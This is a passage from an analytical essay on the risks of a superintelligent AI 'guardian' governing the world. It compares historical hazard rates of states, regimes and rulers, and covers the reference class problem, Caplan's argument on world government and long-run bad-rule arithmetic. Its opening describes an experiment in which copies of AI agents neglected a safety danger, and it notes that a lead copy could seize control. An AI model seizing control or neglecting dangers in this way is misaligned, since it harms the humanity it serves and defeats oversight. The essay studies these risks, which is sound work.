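This evidence comes from today's language models working on short projects, and all five models came from one company. A superintelligent guardian might share memories among its copies or coordinate in ways that these agents couldn't. The agents also all worked towards the same goals, and none tried to break away or take over, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether copies would split into factions. But it does show that identical copies that behave well individually can neglect a danger that one of them alone would have dealt with. A guardian's whole purpose is to notice dangers, so this could be a serious failure even if no copy rebelled.

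Letting the agents chat as a group and review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with the authority to change any part of the program. In separate consulting tasks, an ethics lead with authority over the whole team also helped. A guardian could organise its copies in the same way, but the copy with authority over all the others would be best placed to seize control, as generals were in human governments.

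## Does the historical record overstate a guardian's risk?

The historical record overstates a guardian's risk if a guardian would end the way nineteenth-century states did, but only slightly if it would end the way governments do. The answer depends mostly on which past institutions we compare a guardian with, because states, dynasties, regimes and rulers ended at very different rates and from different causes.

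### The reference class problem

Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. Death rates are high among smokers and low among marathon runners, so the estimate depends on which group the insurer uses. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but there may be too few 60-year-old smokers who run marathons to give a reliable rate.

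The reference class problem remains even if we treat a probability as a degree of belief, because a belief needs grounds and each class supplies different ones. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, and *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on that argument. Hájek proposed treating probabilities as conditional from the start. A guardian would then have one chance of failing given that it is a kind of state and another given that it is a kind of regime. This makes the concept clearer, but we would still have to decide which figure to plan around.

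*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can keep the problem small across many predictions, though they can't solve it for any single one. That is enough for an insurer with thousands of customers, but not for humanity, which would have only one guardian.

No superintelligent AI has governed the world, so the narrowest reference class for a guardian is empty. The next narrowest is the five states without equal rivals, a small and hand-picked sample. Wider classes have more members, but those members differ more from each other. Djuve and colleagues record 7 regimes in Sweden and 45 in Bolivia, which implies a yearly chance of breakdown of about 2.6% in Sweden and at least 19% in Bolivia. They also found that breakdowns were much more common in 1798–1881 and 1913–1995 than in the years between or since. So even someone who is sure that a guardian would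 be like a regime has to choose which regimes and periods to compare it with.

### State, dynasty, regime or ruler

The table gives the rough hazard for each unit and the hazard that would remain if the foreign share disappeared and nothing else changed. The row for dynasties uses only the Song, the Yuan and the Ming.

| Unit | Yearly hazard | Foreign share | Remaining hazard | Chance of then lasting 100 years |
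|---|---|---|---|---|
| States, 1816–1945 | 0.5% | 70% | 0.15% | 86% |
| States since 1945 | 0.09% | 36% | 0.06% | 94% |
| Three Chinese dynasties | 0.4% | two of three | 0.14% | 87% |
| Regimes | about 6% | 18% | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| Authoritarian rulers | about 14% | 5% | 13.6% | almost none |

Removing foreign enemies cuts a nineteenth-century state's hazard to about a third. Comparing the guardian with a regime instead of a state makes the estimate of the remaining hazard more than thirty times higher. The estimate therefore depends much more on whether the guardian is compared with a state or a regime than on the exact share of states that died by conquest.

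A state resembles a guardian because its offices, records and police outlast the people who run them, much as a guardian's computers might outlast any one version of its software. But a state also survives when new leaders reverse its purposes. In October 1922 King Victor Emmanuel III asked Benito Mussolini to form a government, which at first worked under Italy's existing constitution. A year later, a new electoral law gave two thirds of the seats in the lower house to whichever party came first with at least a quarter of the votes. Italy soon became a dictatorship. A list of state deaths includes none of these events, but Djuve and colleagues count two regime changes, one when the king made his decision and another when the law passed.

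A guardian exists to protect humanity, so if it kept running but served some other purpose, it would have failed as completely as if it had shut down. Regime breakdown is the closer match for that kind of failure, and most regimes broke down from internal causes. Some changes in the regime data closely resemble what a guardian's operators might do. Djuve counts abolishing presidential term limits as a self-coup unless the country is already a fully consolidated autocracy, and severe new restrictions on the opposition can also count.

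Regime change is still only a loose match for a guardian's failure. Many changes led by incumbents were hardly failures, but excluding all of them would still leave regimes with an internal hazard of about 3% a year, roughly twenty times the figure for nineteenth-century states. The regime data can also miss a change of purpose. The Communist Party has ruled China since 1949, but after Mao Zedong's death Deng Xiaoping abandoned much of what Mao had used the party to pursue.

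Past regimes may also be too pessimistic a comparison. All regimes depend on supporters, as *Who Rules?* (2025) points out in a study of how the size and diversity of a regime's supporting coalition affect its survival. A guardian with robot police might need very few supporters, so the rate at which generals and party officials abandoned human governments could be a poor guide to its future.

Dynasties are a useful comparison because each version of a guardian would inherit power from the one before. But a family can keep its throne and lose control, as Japan's emperors did under the shoguns. A single ruler is like a guardian in having one set of goals, but rulers age and have to trust ambitious colleagues, and copies of an AI might do neither. Both comparisons help with particular dangers, such as a bad succession. Regimes seem the least unsatisfactory comparison for the overall risk that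 a guardian stops doing its job.

### A formula for the guardian's hazard

We can put the pieces together as follows:

guardian hazard = h(1 − s)m + n

The first term is the earlier formula for hazard substitution, where h is the hazard of the chosen unit, s is the share of that hazard that comes from rivals, and m replaces k as the change in internal danger. The new term, n, is the yearly risk from dangers with no human precedent. The table shows the first term as a multiple of h.

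| Conquest share (s) | m = 0.7 | m = 1 | m = 1.5 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.14h | 0.2h | 0.3h | 0.6h |
| 0.7 (states, 1816–1992) | 0.21h | 0.3h | 0.45h | 0.9h |
| 0.36 (states since 1945) | 0.45h | 0.64h | 0.96h | 1.92h |
| 0.18 (regimes) | 0.57h | 0.82h | 1.23h | 2.46h |
| 0.1 | 0.63h | 0.9h | 1.35h | 2.7h |

The evidence best supports the table's three middle rows and first three columns. None of the counts gave a conquest share as high as 0.8, and only the count of fallen dictators gave one below 0.1. Nothing in the record suggests that internal danger triples when enemies disappear. The entries in those rows and columns range from 0.21h to 1.23h, so before we add n, the historical record could overstate the danger almost fivefold or understate it by about a fifth.

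The evidence for m and s is weaker than the table suggests. The range for m came mainly from evidence about state deaths. The only estimate for regimes was that ending open disputes might raise the internal danger by about 4%, which would give 0.85h. The values of s come from counting endings, and they are too high if conquerors often took states that were about to collapse anyway.

The other unknown is n. If m is 1, the record overstates the total risk only when n is smaller than the danger rivals used to pose. That danger was about 0.36% a year for states before 1945, 0.03% for states since then, and 1.1% for regimes. If every copy of a guardian shared a flaw that had a 0.1% chance of causing disaster each year, the guardian would be in less danger than a pre-1945 state or a regime, but in more danger than a modern state with hostile neighbours.

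The range for m also covers only what happens to human institutions when they lose their rivals. If an AI could preserve its goals by copying them, its internal danger might be a hundredth of a regime's. The historical record would then greatly overstate the guardian's risk, but because it is a machine, not because it has no rivals. That argument is about engineering, and the history of conquest adds little to it.

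### What else rivals did

The formula counts every ending as a loss, even when the fall of a murderous ruler rescues his people. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, as 80,000 Hours notes, and their rule ended when Vietnam invaded. Foreign armies also ended Nazi rule in Germany. These invasions are counted as danger from rivals, just like the partition of Poland, so a calculation that subtracts this danger also leaves out the rescues.

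Foreign countries also helped people who could not overthrow their own government. The legal scholar Ilya Somin stresses the right to leave in a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, noting that it let millions escape bad governments by moving to the United States. Emigration can also weaken a regime. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way in the weeks before their government fell. Somin adds that states compete for workers and investment, which gives them a reason to copy policies that succeed elsewhere.

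Another state can also take over when a government fails. Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion, was nearly bankrupt in the early 1930s. Its legislature asked Britain to suspend self-government, and commissioners appointed from London ran the country until it joined Canada in 1949. Many Newfoundlanders resented this, but the commissioners kept the hospitals open. If a worldwide guardian failed, there would be no functioning government elsewhere to step in.

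Rivals were unreliable rescuers, though, because they acted when it suited them. The Soviet Union helped destroy Nazi Germany, but in 1939 it had joined Germany in dividing Poland. Rivals also kept bad regimes in power. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years beside a much freer and richer South Korea, partly because Chinese troops saved the regime in 1950. So losing outside correction matters, but less than the best examples suggest.

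### Caplan's argument about a world without outsiders

*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) considers what would happen if a totalitarian government ruled the whole world. The Soviet and Chinese regimes became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the chapter, Caplan thinks this was largely because their successors could see that freer countries were doing better. A world government would have no freer countries to be compared with and no foreign army to face. If technology also helped it watch its citizens or keep its leaders alive, it might last a very long time.

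In a passage that Econlib (2008) reprints, Caplan put the chance that such a government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand at 5%. In a later profile, 80,000 Hours put the risk below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both numbers are guesses, and they differ partly because 80,000 Hours counts only regimes that last for many millennia or forever.

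The weakest step in the argument is the claim about successors. Stalin's colleagues had another reason to end the terror. He had killed so many people in their position that they would have wanted to be safe from the next Stalin even if no freer country had existed. A reader of Econlib objected instead that a world government would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers. This is less convincing, because a frightened government can invent enemies at home.

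In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives a better reason for doubt. He agrees that a world government, even a harmful one, could preserve itself more easily without outside threats, but he expects it to over-reach and promise more than it can deliver. In 1795, Immanuel Kant similarly worried that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Old Kingdom Egypt also counts against such an order being permanent, since it broke up with no equal nearby. But it lasted about five centuries, which would be a terribly long time to live under a totalitarian government.

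Caplan also thought that exaggerated fear of other catastrophes could lead countries to unite, and that unification might be the greater threat. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2017) likewise calls global governance a problematic solution to existential threats. The case for a guardian rests on similar fears, so Caplan's objection applies to it even if some of those fears, unlike the ones he had in mind, are well founded.

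### A lower risk and a higher cost

If Caplan is even partly right, having no rivals makes a good guardian safer and a bad one harder to remove. Let g be the yearly chance that a government turns against its people, and r the yearly chance that a spell of bad rule ends and a good government follows. In the long run, the share of time people spend under bad rule is

g / (g + r)

Suppose ordinary governments turn bad after 200 good years on average, and each bad spell lasts 20 years. People then spend about 9% of the time under bad rule. Suppose a guardian turns bad after 1,000 good years on average, but each bad spell lasts 2,000 years because nobody outside can end it. The share rises to 67%.

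The guardian does less badly at first because it starts out good. Over the first thousand years, people would spend about 89 years under bad rule with ordinary governments and about 321 with the guardian. The guardian would match ordinary governments over that period only if it turned bad about once in 4,500 years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a guardian could fail one-fifth as often as ordinary governments and still cause more than three times as many years of bad rule.

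The risk also depends on whether humanity could recover afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, distinguishes a dark age, which leaves humanity's prospects intact once it ends, from an existential catastrophe, which ruins them even if it does not last forever. Past dark ages were usually regional, so people elsewhere kept the knowledge and institutions that the survivors needed. If a worldwide guardian came to an end, there might be nobody elsewhere who had kept them.

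### Would a trustworthy guardian need rivals?

Supporters of a guardian can reply that all of this assumes the guardian goes wrong. If the guardian is trustworthy, outsiders have nothing to correct, and a rival that overthrew it could only do harm.

The reply has some merit. If a guardian's character never changes, the only doubt is whether it was good to begin with. If it was bad, and its rule still lasted 2,000 years on average, people could expect to spend about 790 of the first thousand years under bad rule. An 11% chance of a bad guardian therefore carries about as many expected years of bad rule as ordinary governments do, which is 89. Anyone more than 89% sure that the guardian is good should prefer it, even though a bad one would be hard to remove.

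But that calculation treats a bad year under a guardian as no worse than a bad year under one government among many. Under a bad guardian, everyone would be a victim and would have nowhere to go. If we count each of its bad years as ten ordinary ones, the confidence needed rises to about 99%. The calculation also assumes that the guardian's character never changes, which matters even more. The 321 bad years came from a guardian that everyone rightly trusted on the first day, but that had a 0.1% chance of turning bad each year.

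It would also be hard to become 99% sure, because people would have to judge the guardian mainly by how it behaved before it took control, when they could still have stopped it. Mussolini governed under the old constitution at first, when the king could easily have dismissed him. The monarchy kept the power to dismiss him for twenty years, but it took a foreign invasion for the king to use it. He dismissed Mussolini in July 1943, about two weeks after Allied troops landed in Sicily.

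Elections or courts could do some of what rivals did, if the guardian had to obey them. Somin doubts that voting would be enough, since nothing guarantees that a world government would stay democratic. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that voters, who already know too little about national politics, would be even worse informed about a world government. They would also have no other world government to compare it with.

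A guardian that prevented only wars and engineered pandemics, and left everything else to separate countries, would lose less, because people could still move between countries and copy whichever was best governed. But nobody could leave the guardian itself, and it would have to resist taking on more. Somin notes that central governments in federations often stifle competition among their regions, and a guardian could do the same with no outside power to object.
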